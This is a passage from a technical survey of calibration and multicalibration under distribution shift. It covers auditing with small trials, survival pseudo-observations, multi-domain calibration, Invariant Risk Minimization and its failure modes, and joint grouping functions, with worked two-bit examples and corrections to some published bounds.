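The audit removed only some of the bias that the theorem is about. With 500 training cases and the strongest shift, the T-learner underestimated the average effect by 5.2, and the audited version underestimated it by 3.5. The true density ratio was an exponential function that included the product X₁X₂, which a linear auditor can only approximate.

The audit was also sometimes unstable. With 2,000 training cases and a shift intensity of 1, its average squared error was 541, compared with about 14 at the neighbouring intensities. The average bias there suggests that a single run that overestimated the average effect by more than 100 could account for nearly all of this error.

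### Auditing with a small trial

If a small randomised trial is available, a developer can deal with hidden confounding by training on a large observational dataset and auditing on the trial, where randomisation makes the treated and untreated patients comparable. However, trial participants often differ from the patients for whom the predictions are meant.

Kern and colleagues simulated this with 500 observational cases and 500 trial cases. Under the strongest shift between the two, a T-learner trained on observational data misestimated the average effect by 7.4, and a causal forest trained on the trial misestimated it by 9.5. Auditing the T-learner on the trial reduced its bias to 4.7 with ridge regression and 0.95 with trees. Without the shift, the forest trained on the trial was almost unbiased, while the audited models were off by about 4.

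They found a similar benefit in data from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a trial of hormone replacement therapy alongside an observational study. Auditing on even a small sample from the trial reduced the bias in the estimated effect on blood pressure. The true effects are unknown in real data, so the researchers used estimates from a separate sample of the trial as the benchmark.

### Survival times

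Medical studies often end, or lose contact with patients, before the outcome is known. If a patient leaves a five-year study after two years, the study has no record of whether they survived to year five, and the patient is called censored. Dropping censored patients can bias the results, because people who die early are more likely to have a known outcome.

Ye and Li (2024), in *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability*, replace each patient's outcome with a number that they can compute despite the censoring. They start from the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival to time t, which takes the share of patients still under observation who survive each successive death time, and multiplies these shares. If S is the estimate from all N patients and S₋ᵢ is the estimate without patient i, that patient's pseudo-observation is

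N × S − (N − 1) × S₋ᵢ.

Suppose there are four patients. One dies after one year, one is censored after two, one dies after three, and one is still alive after six. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival to year five is 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375. Without the censored patient it is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so that patient's pseudo-observation is 4 × 0.375 − 3 × 1/3 = 0.5. The other three patients' values, in order, are 0, −0.5 and 1.5. The four values average 0.375, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, but −0.5 and 1.5 cannot be probabilities. Ye and Li found that forcing the values into the range from 0 to 1 makes predictions worse, so they treat the task as regression on a numerical outcome.

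The boosting algorithm then works as usual, with pseudo-observations in place of outcomes. The guarantee is for the average survival probability in the target at a chosen time, or for the average survival time counted up to that time. The bound has the same form as in Ye and Li's transfer theorem, and a richer audit class extends it to calibration within groups in the same way. Each time point needs its own fit, so a patient's predicted chance of surviving five years can be higher than their predicted chance of surviving three.

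The extra assumption, in its simplest version, is that censoring is unrelated to survival, to the inputs and to whether a patient belongs to the source or the target. This fails when, for example, patients stop attending because they are getting sicker. A weaker version lets censoring depend on a few recorded categories, such as sex. The algorithm uses only patients whose status at time t is known, and divides each one's outcome by the estimated chance of remaining uncensored. A survivor with an 80% chance of remaining uncensored counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25, which makes up for similar patients who dropped out. This requires a correct model of the censoring.

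Ye and Li tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 cases, repeating each simulation 100 times. Two yes/no inputs represented sex and minority status. In the mild shift, the density ratio was about five times as high for patients with both characteristics as for otherwise identical patients with neither. In the strong shift, it was about 120 times as high.

Under the mild shift, propensity score reweighting had low bias, and fitting a separate propensity model for each subgroup reduced it further. The audited models did about as well overall and much better than the same linear models and random forests without an audit. Under the strong shift, both reweighting and the unaudited models gave poor estimates, and an audited model always gave the most accurate predictions. The propensity model had the correct logistic form, so reweighting probably failed because a few cases had very large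 weights. Neither ridge nor tree auditors were consistently better. Bias tended to grow at later times, when censoring leaves fewer patients under observation.

Suttaket and Kok (2025), in *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization*, train a survival model to be calibrated within groups instead of correcting its calibration afterwards. Their model, GRADUATE, balances calibration against the ability to rank patients by risk. They prove that, with high probability, the training method finds a nearly optimal solution that satisfies the calibration constraints.

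## Calibration in every training domain and invariant prediction

Most of the guarantees so far assume covariate shift. Multi-domain calibration is meant for concept shift, and it uses the differences between the training domains as evidence of what might change in a new domain.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, require that

E[Y | f(X) = v, domain e] = v, for every training domain e and every score v that f gives in e.

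Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to equal numbers of patients at two hospitals. Of these patients, 85% are ill at one hospital and 95% at the other. The score is calibrated on the pooled data but not at either hospital. This suggests that the model relies on a spurious feature, an input whose relation to the outcome changes between domains.

Wald and colleagues use lung cancer as an example. Smoking causes cancer, which causes some of the signs on a chest X-ray, and neither relationship should depend on the hospital. But technicians also mark X-rays, and at some hospitals these marks may be more common on cancer patients' X-rays. A model that uses the marks can be miscalibrated at hospitals where technicians mark X-rays differently. The causal model behind this example assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the hospital affects the outcome only through recorded causes such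 as smoking.

### Invariant predictors

A related condition drops the requirement that the score be correct. A predictor is invariant if each score means the same event frequency in every domain:

E[Y | f(X) = v, domain e] = E[Y | f(X) = v, domain e′],

for all training domains e and e′ and every score v that occurs in both. Wald and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent up to a relabelling of the scores.

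One direction is immediate. If f is calibrated in every domain, both sides of the equation equal v, so f is invariant.

In the other direction, if f is invariant, the event frequency among cases with score v is the same number, g(v), in every domain. Replacing every score v with g(v) gives a new predictor. In each domain, the cases that had score v now have a score equal to their event frequency. If g maps two old scores to the same new one, both sets of cases have that frequency, so the merged set does too. The new predictor is therefore calibrated in every domain.

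This is Roth's one-step repair applied to several domains at once, so it cannot increase the squared error in any of them. It would fail in the two-hospital example, because the score of 0.9 would have to become 0.85 at one hospital and 0.95 at the other. Wu and colleagues later extended the equivalence to predictors that are only approximately invariant.

### The two-bit example

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studies a problem small enough to solve by hand. The outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two inputs, a stable bit and a spurious bit, are noisy copies of it. The stable bit is wrong 25% of the time in every domain. The spurious bit is wrong 10% of the time in the first training domain, 20% in the second and 90% in the target. Given the outcome, the two bits' errors are independent.

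When both bits are 1 in the first domain, the probability that the outcome is 1 is 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.964. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Stable bit | Spurious bit | Event frequency, domain 1 | Event frequency, domain 2 | Event frequency, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.964 | 0.923 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.429 | 0.964 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.571 | 0.036 |
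| 0 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.750 |

A predictor fitted to equal amounts of data from the two training domains gives these rows scores of 0.944, 0.346, 0.654 and 0.056. Its yes/no predictions follow the spurious bit, so they are wrong 90% of the time in the target. Its average squared error rises from 0.11 in training to 0.49 in the target, nearly twice the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would give.

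Calibration in both training domains rules this predictor out. A predictor here is just a choice of four scores, one for each row of the table. Rows with the same score form a group, and the group's event frequency must equal that score in both domains. There are only a few cases to check:

- A row with a score of its own fails, because all four frequencies differ between the two domains. This also rules out giving three rows the same score, since the fourth would be alone.
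- If all four rows share a score, the frequency is 0.5 in both domains, so a constant score of 0.5 is calibrated.
- If the rows form pairs according to the stable bit, the frequencies are 0.75 and 0.25 in both domains. Scores of 0.75 and 0.25 are therefore calibrated.
- If the rows form pairs according to the spurious bit, the frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1 in one domain and 0.8 and 0.2 in the other, so no scores work.
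- If one pair contains the rows where the bits agree and the other the rows where they disagree, the frequency is 0.5 in both pairs. This is the constant predictor again.

Only the stable-bit predictor and the constant are left. Both remain calibrated in the target, but the constant is uninformative, so the developer must also require accuracy. The stable-bit predictor has a squared error of 0.1875 in every domain, compared with 0.25 for the constant, so choosing the more accurate predictor correctly selects the stable-bit one.

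### Targets outside the range of the training domains

The target in this example is well outside the range of the training data, since the spurious bit goes from being usually right to being usually wrong. Calibration still carries over because the condition is linear in the distribution. For each score v, it says that

E_e[1{f(X) = v} (Y − v)] = 0,

where the indicator 1{f(X) = v} is 1 for cases with score v and 0 for all others. Suppose the joint distribution of inputs and outcome in the target is a weighted sum of those in the training domains, P_target = Σ c_e P_e. The target average is then the same weighted sum of the training averages. These are all zero, so the target average is zero too.

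The weights c_e must add up to 1, but some can be negative as long as no probability in the target is negative. In the two-bit example, the probability of each combination of bits and outcome is a linear function of the spurious bit's error rate. The error rate is 0.1 in the first domain, 0.2 in the second and 0.9 in the target. Since 0.9 = −7 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.2, the target is −7 times the first domain plus 8 times the second. For example, the event happens and both bits equal 1 in 33.75% of cases in the first domain and 30% in the second, and −7 × 0.3375 + 8 × 0.30 = 0.0375, which is the share in the target.

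Positive weights describe ordinary mixtures of the training domains, for which calibration on the pooled data may be enough. For example, the predictor fitted to the pooled data is perfectly calibrated on a target where the spurious bit is wrong 15% of the time, because this target is an equal mixture of the two domains. Negative weights describe extrapolation, where calibration in each domain separately has an advantage.

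Extrapolation also amplifies errors. Taking absolute values in the same argument gives

ECE_target ≤ Σ |c_e| × ECE_e.

The pooled predictor has an ECE of 0.043 in each training domain, which many developers would consider good. But the absolute weights add up to 15, and its ECE in the target is 15 × 0.043 = 0.64, exactly the limit. To guarantee an ECE of at most 0.05 on this target, a developer would need to reduce the ECE to about 0.003 in both training domains.

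The argument covers any shift within the span of the training domains but none outside it. The stable bit is wrong 25% of the time in both training domains, so the same is true in every weighted sum of them. If its error rate rises to 30% at a new hospital, no weighted sum of the training domains matches that hospital, and the calibrated scores there are 0.70 and 0.30 instead of 0.75 and 0.25.

### Invariant Risk Minimization

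*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) had already made the idea of invariance across domains familiar in machine learning. The paper describes an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass, so it learns to recognise grass and then fails to recognise a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows are on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in those from another, the difference is a clue that the background is unreliable. The common practice of shuffling the photographs together removes this clue.

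Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) splits a predictor into a representation Φ(X), which summarises the inputs, and a rule that turns the summary into a prediction. The same rule must be the best one for that summary in every training domain. Among all pairs that satisfy this constraint, IRM chooses the one with the lowest total loss.

With squared error, the best rule predicts the average outcome among cases with the same summary Φ(X). A single rule can therefore be best in every domain only if E[Y | Φ(X) = z] is the same in every domain where the summary z occurs. If the summary is the score itself, this condition defines an invariant predictor. IRM's second requirement, low loss, excludes useless solutions such as a constant.

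The exact problem is very hard to solve, because checking whether a rule is the best one means solving another optimisation problem in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which multiplies all the predictions by a number w and measures how quickly the loss changes at w = 1. It adds the square of this slope, times a constant, to the loss in each domain. For half the squared error, the slope is

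E_e[f(X) (f(X) − Y)].

A zero IRMv1 penalty is a weaker condition than calibration. A predictor is calibrated in domain e if E_e[h(f(X)) (Y − f(X))] = 0 for every function h of the score. The penalty is zero if this holds for just h(v) = v, so errors at different scores can cancel, much as they did in the multiaccurate predictor for groups G and not-G.

Kamath and colleagues found a two-bit problem in which this happens. The stable bit is wrong 10% of the time, and the spurious bit is wrong 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other. They code the outcome as −1 or 1, but the table shows the predictions converted to probabilities. The last column shows the predictor that IRMv1 approaches as the weight on its penalty grows.

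| Stable bit | Spurious bit | Event frequency, domain 1 | Event frequency, domain 2 | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.973 | 0.964 | 0.978 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.692 | 0.750 | 0.647 |

The rows where the stable bit is 0 are mirror images of these. The predictions are too extreme when the bits agree and too moderate when they disagree, and these errors cancel in the penalty. This predictor scores better on the IRMv1 objective than the stable-bit predictor because its squared error is lower in both training domains (0.075 and 0.084, versus 0.09). On a target domain where the spurious bit is wrong 90% of the time, its squared error rises to 0.19, while the stable-bit predictor's stays at 0.09. Even a predictor fitted to the pooled data has lower squared error there than the IRMv1 predictor.

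Adding training domains would not help as long as the spurious bit is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. A similar failure can occur whenever the stable bit is wrong less than about 15% of the time. In the original example, where the stable bit is wrong 25% of the time, IRMv1 finds the stable-bit predictor. Calibration in both domains rules out the false solution in either case, which is why Wald and colleagues base their training penalty on calibration error.

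Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on Colored MNIST, images of handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues had coloured red or green, with colour as the spurious bit. IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training in the target domain with the original error rates, but the two methods did about equally well with the rates from the failure case. When the researchers chose the model that best met each method's training objective, both methods did about as well as a constant prediction. The failure was milder than the theory predicts, probably because a network does not find the exact optimum.

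*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) addresses this failure by combining the IRMv1 penalty with the V-REx penalty on differences in average loss between domains. This works in the two-bit problem because the false solution has different losses in the two training domains, while the stable-bit predictor has the same loss in both.

An invariant predictor's loss can still differ between domains, as another example from Kamath and colleagues shows. Inputs X₁ and X₂ each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every domain, the chance of the event is 0.5 + 0.15X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.5 + 0.15X₂ given X₂ alone, but the chance given both inputs varies between domains. An invariant predictor can therefore use either input, but not both. If X₂ is rarely 0 in the training domains, the predictor based on X₂ has the lower loss, and IRM selects it. In a target domain where X₂ is nearly always 0, this predictor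 gives almost everyone a score of 0.5. It is still calibrated, but the predictor based on X₁ would have been more useful.

### How many domains a linear predictor needs

Two domains are enough in the two-bit example because there are only four possible inputs. With continuous inputs, a predictor has many more ways to combine spurious features so that their changes cancel. Wald and colleagues calculate how many domains are enough to rule this out when the features are normally distributed and the score is a function of their weighted sum.

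Take one stable feature A and one spurious feature Z. The event has the same base rate η in every domain. A has mean m when the event happens and −m when it does not, with variance 1. Z has mean μ when the event happens and −μ when it does not, with variance σ². μ and σ² may change from domain to domain.

The predictor uses the sum S = uA + wZ. Given the outcome, S is normal with average ±(um + wμ) and variance u² + w²σ². By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the event given S are

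log(η / (1 − η)) + 2S × (um + wμ) / (u² + w²σ²).

For S to mean the same risk in every domain, the fraction must be the same in every domain. It cannot be zero, because S would then carry no information and only a constant score would be calibrated. Multiplying u and w by the same number only changes the scale of S, so one can choose the scale that makes the fraction equal to 1. Rearranging gives

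w²σ² − wμ = um − u².

The right side does not depend on the domain, so w²σ² − wμ must be equal across domains. Setting w = 0 always satisfies this condition, and the predictor then ignores the spurious feature.

With two domains, another solution may exist. For example, let m = 1, with μ = 1 and σ² = 1 in the first domain and μ = 2 and σ² = 3 in the second. With w = 0.5, the left side is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 in the first domain and 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 in the second. The right side also equals −0.25 if u is about 1.21. This predictor is perfectly calibrated in both domains, although it uses the spurious feature.

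Suppose a third domain has μ = −1 and σ² = 1, so that the spurious feature's association with the outcome is reversed. The left side is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and calibration fails. If the base rate is 50%, a patient with S = 1 receives a score of 0.88 but has a true risk of about 0.70.

On a plot of σ² against μ, each domain is a point, and a non-zero w requires all the points to lie on one straight line. Two points always lie on a line, but a third lies on it only by coincidence. Two domains can still be enough if they differ only in μ or only in σ², because then no non-zero w solves the equation.

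For d spurious features, the theorem requires more than 2d domains in general position. This is a precise way of saying that no such coincidence occurs. In domain e, let μ_e now be the vector of the spurious features' averages and Σ_e their covariance matrix. A vector of spurious weights w must satisfy

wᵀΣ_e w − μ_eᵀw = c

in every domain, with the same c. This means that the vector (w, −c) is orthogonal to (Σ_e w − μ_e, 1) for every e. General position says that, for any non-zero w, these vectors span all d + 1 dimensions. Only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so w must be zero. The predictor then uses only stable features, and it is calibrated in every domain that follows the model, however far the spurious features shift.

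Wald and colleagues prove that domains chosen at random from a continuous distribution are almost certain to be in general position. They also show that d + 2 domains are enough for d spurious features if, within each domain, those features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Five hospitals would therefore be enough for two spurious features in general, or three in this special case, but image models may have thousands.

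They prove a similar result for a numerical outcome. Some features now cause the outcome, and their distribution may change between domains, while the outcome affects the spurious features. Calibration here means that the predicted average and variance are both right. With d_c causal features and d spurious ones, a linear predictor that is calibrated in more than max(d_c + 2, d) domains must give the causal features their true weights and the spurious ones a weight of zero. For ten causal and five spurious features, this takes 13 domains. The proof also needs non-degeneracy conditions, including that the average outcome differs between at least two domains.

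These theorems assume linear predictors and unlimited data from each domain. The classification theorem also assumes that the base rate η is fixed across domains, because a change in η alone would shift the log-odds and miscalibrate even a predictor that uses only stable features. Wald and colleagues describe their theory as motivation for the method, not as a full justification for using it in practice.

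### Too few domains

The original IRM theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues also requires many domains. It covers linear representations and needs more than D − r + D/r domains, where D is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent combinations of inputs that the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and ten combinations, this is more than 100 domains. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and report that two domains were often enough in their experiments.

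Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that the number of training domains IRM needs depends on the number of spurious features. In their model, the features are normally distributed, and the spurious ones all have the same variance within each domain. If there are d spurious features and at most d domains, and the domains' mean vectors for those features are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies IRM's constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower loss than the best stable predictor, so IRM will choose a predictor that uses spurious features.

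The same construction shows that a predictor can be calibrated in every training domain and still rely on spurious features. Suppose there are two hospitals and two independent spurious features, each with variance 1. When the event happens, the features average 3 and 1 at the first hospital, and 1 and 3 at the second. When it does not, the averages have the opposite sign. Each feature's relation to the outcome differs between the hospitals, but their sum averages ±4 at both. A predictor based on the sum is calibrated at both hospitals, and with a base rate of 50% its yes/no predictions are wrong only 0.2% of the time. A stable feature with average ±1 and variance 1 would give wrong predictions 16% of the time. At a third hospital where the features average 1 and −3 when the event happens, their sum averages −2 instead of 4, and the predictor is wrong 92% of the time.

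Requiring accuracy removed the useless constant in the two-bit example, but here it leads the developer to prefer the predictor that fails. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that predictors based only on spurious features can beat the best stable predictor in training, and argue that this is most likely when there are far fewer domains than spurious features.

They also state that more than d domains are enough for IRM, under mild conditions. This bound seems to be one domain too low. The example with features A and Z has one spurious feature and two domains, but a given value of the sum S corresponds to the same risk in both. S therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and it predicts better than A alone in both domains. This solution is not a rare coincidence, because it survives small changes in the averages or variances. Wald and colleagues' figure of d + 2 domains is safer for both methods.

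### Flexible predictors

Comparing the number of training domains with the number of features no longer works for non-linear predictors. Arjovsky and colleagues report that they could not find a suitable version of general position for the non-linear case. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) later attempted this case using causal modelling, since IRM's main theorem covers only linear models.

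If the inputs reveal which domain a case comes from, a predictor can be calibrated in every training domain and still rely on a spurious feature. Suppose the original two-bit example had a third input, such as a label on the scan that names the hospital. A flexible predictor could then use the column of the table for that hospital. When both bits are 1, it would give a score of 0.964 at the first hospital and 0.923 at the second. It would be perfectly calibrated in both domains and have an average squared error of 0.106, compared with 0.1875 for the stable-bit predictor. But it would rely heavily on the spurious bit, and the training data would not determine what it should do at a third hospital. Removing the label may not be enough, because a scanner's image quality can identify the hospital just as well.

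Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a related result for non-linear representations. They draw a ball around the typical values of the spurious features in each training domain. Their predictor uses only stable features inside these balls, and everywhere else it uses all the features, as a model fitted to the pooled data would.

With many spurious features, almost all training cases fall inside the balls. The share outside is at most exp(−d × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8), where ε sets the size of the balls. With d = 1,000 spurious features and ε = 1.5, this is about 3 in 100 trillion. No realistic amount of training data could distinguish this predictor from the best stable one, and its calibration error in the training domains is negligible. In a domain whose spurious features have moderately different averages, nearly all cases fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like the pooled model.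 If the spurious relationships reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong in almost every case.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that invariance helps a flexible model only if the training domains roughly cover the space of possible domains, in which case ordinary training would also work. They prove that a bad solution exists, but not that training will find it. The training objective doesn't rule it out, so a developer who assumes it won't occur is relying on the model or the training method to favour simple solutions.

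Stronger assumptions about how domains vary can restore the guarantee. Kamath and colleagues consider families of domains controlled by a parameter, such as the spurious bit's error rate. If the inputs take finitely many values and every probability is an analytic function of the parameter, then almost any two domains are enough to determine which predictors are invariant across the whole family. An analytic function, such as a polynomial, is determined by its values on any small interval, so a relationship that varies anywhere in the family must also vary within the training range.

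Continuity alone is not enough. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous family in which infinitely many training domains, filling a quarter of the parameter's range, still lead to the wrong answer because the relationship changes only outside that quarter. With continuous inputs, their positive result requires an interval of training domains instead of two. The developer therefore has to know something about how hospitals can differ, and cannot learn it from the training hospitals alone.

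### Small samples and perfect fits

Real domains supply limited data, so even an invariant predictor will look slightly miscalibrated in each. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three training domains in which the stable bit is wrong 25% of the time and the spurious bit is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. To imitate sampling noise, they changed the stable bit's error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and the spurious bit's by at most half a percentage point. IRMv1 found the stable-bit predictor with the exact rates, even when its penalty was very large, but a large penalty left only the constant predictor when the rates were noisy.

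A developer therefore has to allow some error, and the right amount is hard to choose. If the tolerance is too small, no useful predictor passes, but the pooled predictor in the original two-bit example would have passed with a tolerance of 0.05 on the ECE.

Large models have a further problem because they can fit every training label. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) studies linear classifiers with far more input features than training examples. The data come from two domains and contain a stable signal in one direction, a spurious signal in another, and noise in every direction. The spurious signal varies in strength between domains and may reverse in new ones. In this setting, calibration across domains, like several other invariance and fairness criteria, requires the classifier to ignore the spurious direction.

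They prove that, for suitable signal strengths and a large enough number of inputs, three things hold with high probability:

- A two-stage algorithm that does not fit the training data perfectly finds a classifier with an error rate as low as desired, even in the worst new domain.
- Classifiers that fit the training data perfectly exist and are easy to find.
- Any learned classifier that fits every training case with at least a fixed margin is wrong at least half the time in the worst new domain.

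This happens because the training cases are the only evidence of where the signals lie. With so many inputs, a learned classifier is in effect a weighted sum of the training cases. To fit every case in the domain with the strong spurious signal, it must give those cases substantial weight, so it also picks up the spurious signal. There is a perfect fit that ignores the spurious direction, but no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from other perfect fits using the training data.

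The theorem applies only when the spurious signal is strong relative to the stable one, when one domain has much less data than the other, or when the required margin is large. But it shows that a perfect fit can be incompatible with invariance even in a simple linear problem.

A perfect fit also makes calibration on the training data meaningless. A classifier that scores every training case 0 or 1 and is always right has an ECE of zero in every training domain, whichever features it uses. The developer must therefore measure calibration on held-out cases from each training domain.

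## Groups defined by outcomes as well as inputs

Wu and colleagues prove that auditing pooled data for many groups is nearly the same as calibrating separately in each hospital when the groups can depend on the outcome Y as well as the inputs X. This lets a developer use multicalibration against concept shift.

### What input-based groups miss

The grouping functions that Ye and Li use depend only on the inputs and the score, which is a function of the inputs. Two patients with identical records therefore have the same weight, even if only one relapsed. Such weights can't represent concept shift, which is a change in the probability of the outcome given the inputs, because they leave that probability unchanged.

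In the two-bit example, the spurious bit is wrong 10% and 20% of the time in the training domains and 90% of the time in the target. The predictor fitted to the pooled training data gives each combination of bits its true event frequency in the pool. It is therefore perfectly multicalibrated on every input-based group, and even an audit with unlimited data would find nothing to correct, but the predictor still fails in the target.

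The density ratio for inputs and outcome together has two factors:

p_target(x, y) / p_source(x, y) = [p_target(x) / p_source(x)] × [p_target(y | x) / p_source(y | x)].

Under covariate shift the second factor is always 1, so the ratio is w(x). Under concept shift that factor depends on y, so no function of x alone can equal the ratio.

### Joint grouping functions

Wu and colleagues therefore use joint grouping functions h(x, y). A predictor f is α-approximately multicalibrated on a collection of them if, for every h in the collection, the source average over the scores v of

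(E_source[h(X, Y) (Y − v) | f(X) = v])²

is at most α. Because this error is squared, √α is the number to compare with an ECE.

Each training domain has its own joint grouping function. Let the source be the pooled data, and for domain e let h_e(x, y) = p_e(x, y) / p_source(x, y). For any function g,

E_source[h_e(X, Y) g(X, Y)] = E_e[g(X, Y)].

This is the same reweighting identity, but it does not require covariate shift, because p_source(x, y) cancels for each combination of inputs and outcome. Auditing the pooled data with the weights h_e therefore checks calibration in domain e.

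In the two-bit example, with equal amounts of data from the two domains, the weight for the first domain is 0.9/0.85 = 1.06 when the spurious bit is right and 0.1/0.15 = 0.67 when it is wrong. A patient with both bits equal to 1 therefore has weight 1.06 if the event happened and 0.67 if it did not. These weights raise the event frequency among such patients from 0.944 to 0.964, its value in the first domain, so the pooled score of 0.944 is too low and fails the audit. The stable-bit predictor passes because the spurious bit's errors are unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same stable bit.

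The developer can estimate the weights without knowing the densities. By Bayes' rule, h_e(x, y) is the probability that a pooled case with inputs x and outcome y came from domain e, divided by the domain's share of the pool. A classifier trained to predict the domain from the inputs and the outcome can estimate this probability, much as a propensity model does from the inputs alone.

### The equivalence theorem

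Following Invariant Risk Minimization, Wu and colleagues treat a predictor as a rule applied to a summary Φ(X) of the inputs. They call it α-approximately invariant if, in every training domain, no other rule applied to the same summary lowers the squared error by more than α. Let D be the smallest domain's share of the pooled data. Their equivalence theorem has two parts:

- A predictor that is α-approximately multicalibrated on the ratios h_e is 2√α-approximately invariant, provided that different summaries always receive different scores.
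- A predictor that is α-approximately invariant is √(α/D)-approximately multicalibrated on the ratios.

The first part follows from applying the reweighting identity at each score. The ECE in domain e is then the average absolute value of the quantity whose average square is at most α, so the ECE is at most √α. The best rule that uses only the score is Roth's one-step repair, which lowers the squared error by the average squared calibration gap. This reduction cannot exceed the ECE because no gap exceeds 1, so the theorem's bound is twice as large as it needs to be.

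The pooled predictor in the two-bit example has α = 0.0028. This limits its ECE to 0.053 in each training domain, close to the actual 0.043. The theorem's bound on the improvement in squared error is much looser, at 0.107, while the best rule improves it by only 0.003.

The condition on summaries is needed because a rule may not use all of its summary. If Φ consists of both bits and the rule uses only the stable one, the scores pass the audit, but a rule using both bits would do better in each training domain.

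The constant in the second part needs correcting, because the weights h_e can be as large as 1/D. The paper's proof then gives √α/D, which is larger than the stated √(α/D). A direct calculation gives a smaller bound than either in most cases of interest. For each score, let d be the calibration gap in domain e, and let r be the fraction of domain e's cases that have that score, divided by the same fraction in the pool. The squared multicalibration error is the average of r²d² over the pool, which equals the average of rd² over domain e. Since r is at most 1/D and the average of d² over the domain is at most α, this error is at most α/D. With D = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.01, compared with 0.1 from the stated formula.

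The 2021 lemma of Wald and colleagues already linked invariance and calibration in both directions, but only when both hold exactly. It also required relabeling the scores, which is unnecessary here because the new definition of invariance requires the rule to be the best one in each domain. When α is zero, the two results are essentially the same. Wu and colleagues describe theirs as stronger because it requires multicalibration on only one source distribution. In practice this saves no data, since estimating h_e still requires knowing which domain each case came from. The theorem mainly extends the lemma to approximate calibration and to targets other than the training domains.

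### No better rescaling, but perhaps a better predictor

Under the extension, no function of the score lowers the squared error by more than 2√α on any target whose density ratio is in the collection. A developer can therefore include ratios for shifts that have not yet occurred at any training hospital, if those ratios can be written down.

The guarantee compares the predictor only with rescalings of its own score, meaning rules that see the score and nothing else. The two-bit target shows how much this leaves out:

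| Predictor | Squared error in the target | After the best rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stable bit | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Fitted to the pooled data | 0.49 | 0.08 |

The constant and the stable-bit predictor both have the guarantee, but neither is the best predictor in the target. A predictor that used both bits and the target's own event frequencies would have a squared error of only 0.08. The pooled predictor can reach this after rescaling because it gives each combination of bits a different score. A hospital that expects to collect outcomes soon may therefore prefer to keep a predictor that uses the spurious bit and recalibrate it later. The stable-bit predictor is safer until then, but rescaling cannot restore the information it loses by ignoring the spurious bit.

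### When no predictor passes

With input-based groups, the true probability p\* always satisfies every requirement. Joint groups offer no such assurance. Take h(x, y) = y with a yes/no outcome, so that the group consists of the patients who relapsed. Calibration within this group requires a score of 1 for all of them. If the collection also contains the constant function 1, the scores must be calibrated overall, so every patient with a score of 1 must relapse. Together the two requirements force f(X) = Y, which is impossible unless the inputs determine the outcome. (The constant matters here, because a score of 1 for everyone satisfies h = y on its own.)

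The same argument works for numerical outcomes. Setting h = 1 gives E[Y | f] = f, and setting h = y then gives E[Y² | f] = f², so Y has zero variance among cases with the same score.

Label shift can produce this problem in ordinary data. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of patients, a disease affects 20% of patients at one and 40% at the other, and sick patients have the same mix of symptoms at both, as do healthy patients. The first hospital's density ratio relative to the pooled data is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for sick patients and 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 for healthy ones, whatever their symptoms. Because this ratio is a weighted sum of y and the constant 1, exact calibration at both hospitals would require perfect prediction. Even a constant score fails, since the base rates differ.

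### The largest collection a predictor can satisfy

Wu and colleagues next ask which joint groups a given calibrated predictor can satisfy. For such a predictor, v is the average outcome at score v, so

E_source[h(X, Y) (Y − v) | f = v] = Cov_source[h(X, Y), Y | f = v].

The predictor passes for a function h exactly when h is uncorrelated with the outcome among cases with the same score. Any weighted sum of such functions also passes, so they form a linear space. An exact audit of the training domains' ratios therefore covers all their weighted sums, which describe the same targets as the weighted-sum argument in the previous section. In the two-bit example, the target's ratio is −7h₁ + 8h₂, which is 0.12 when the spurious bit is right and 6 when it is wrong.

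Adding a constant to a bounded function and rescaling the result gives the density ratio of some possible target distribution. Wu and colleagues use this to prove that the largest feasible collection is the span of the ratios for targets on which no rescaling improves the predictor. They assume continuous grouping functions and densities on a bounded set, though the covariance calculation also works for discrete inputs.

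Even an ordinary input-based group can lie outside this space. The stable-bit predictor passes for the function "the spurious bit is right" but fails for "the spurious bit is 1", because among pooled patients with a score of 0.75, the event frequency is 0.944 if the spurious bit is 1 and 0.346 if it is 0. No predictor can pass an audit for both every input-based group and the training domains' ratios, because only the pooled predictor passes for every input-based group, and it fails for the ratios.

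### Accuracy against invariance

The feasible space has one part for accuracy and one for invariance. Suppose the developer keeps some features Φ and predicts the average outcome given Φ. The accuracy groups are functions of Φ and Y that are uncorrelated with Y at each score, including every function of Φ alone. A predictor multicalibrated on these groups has a squared error in the source no higher than that of the best predictor based on Φ.

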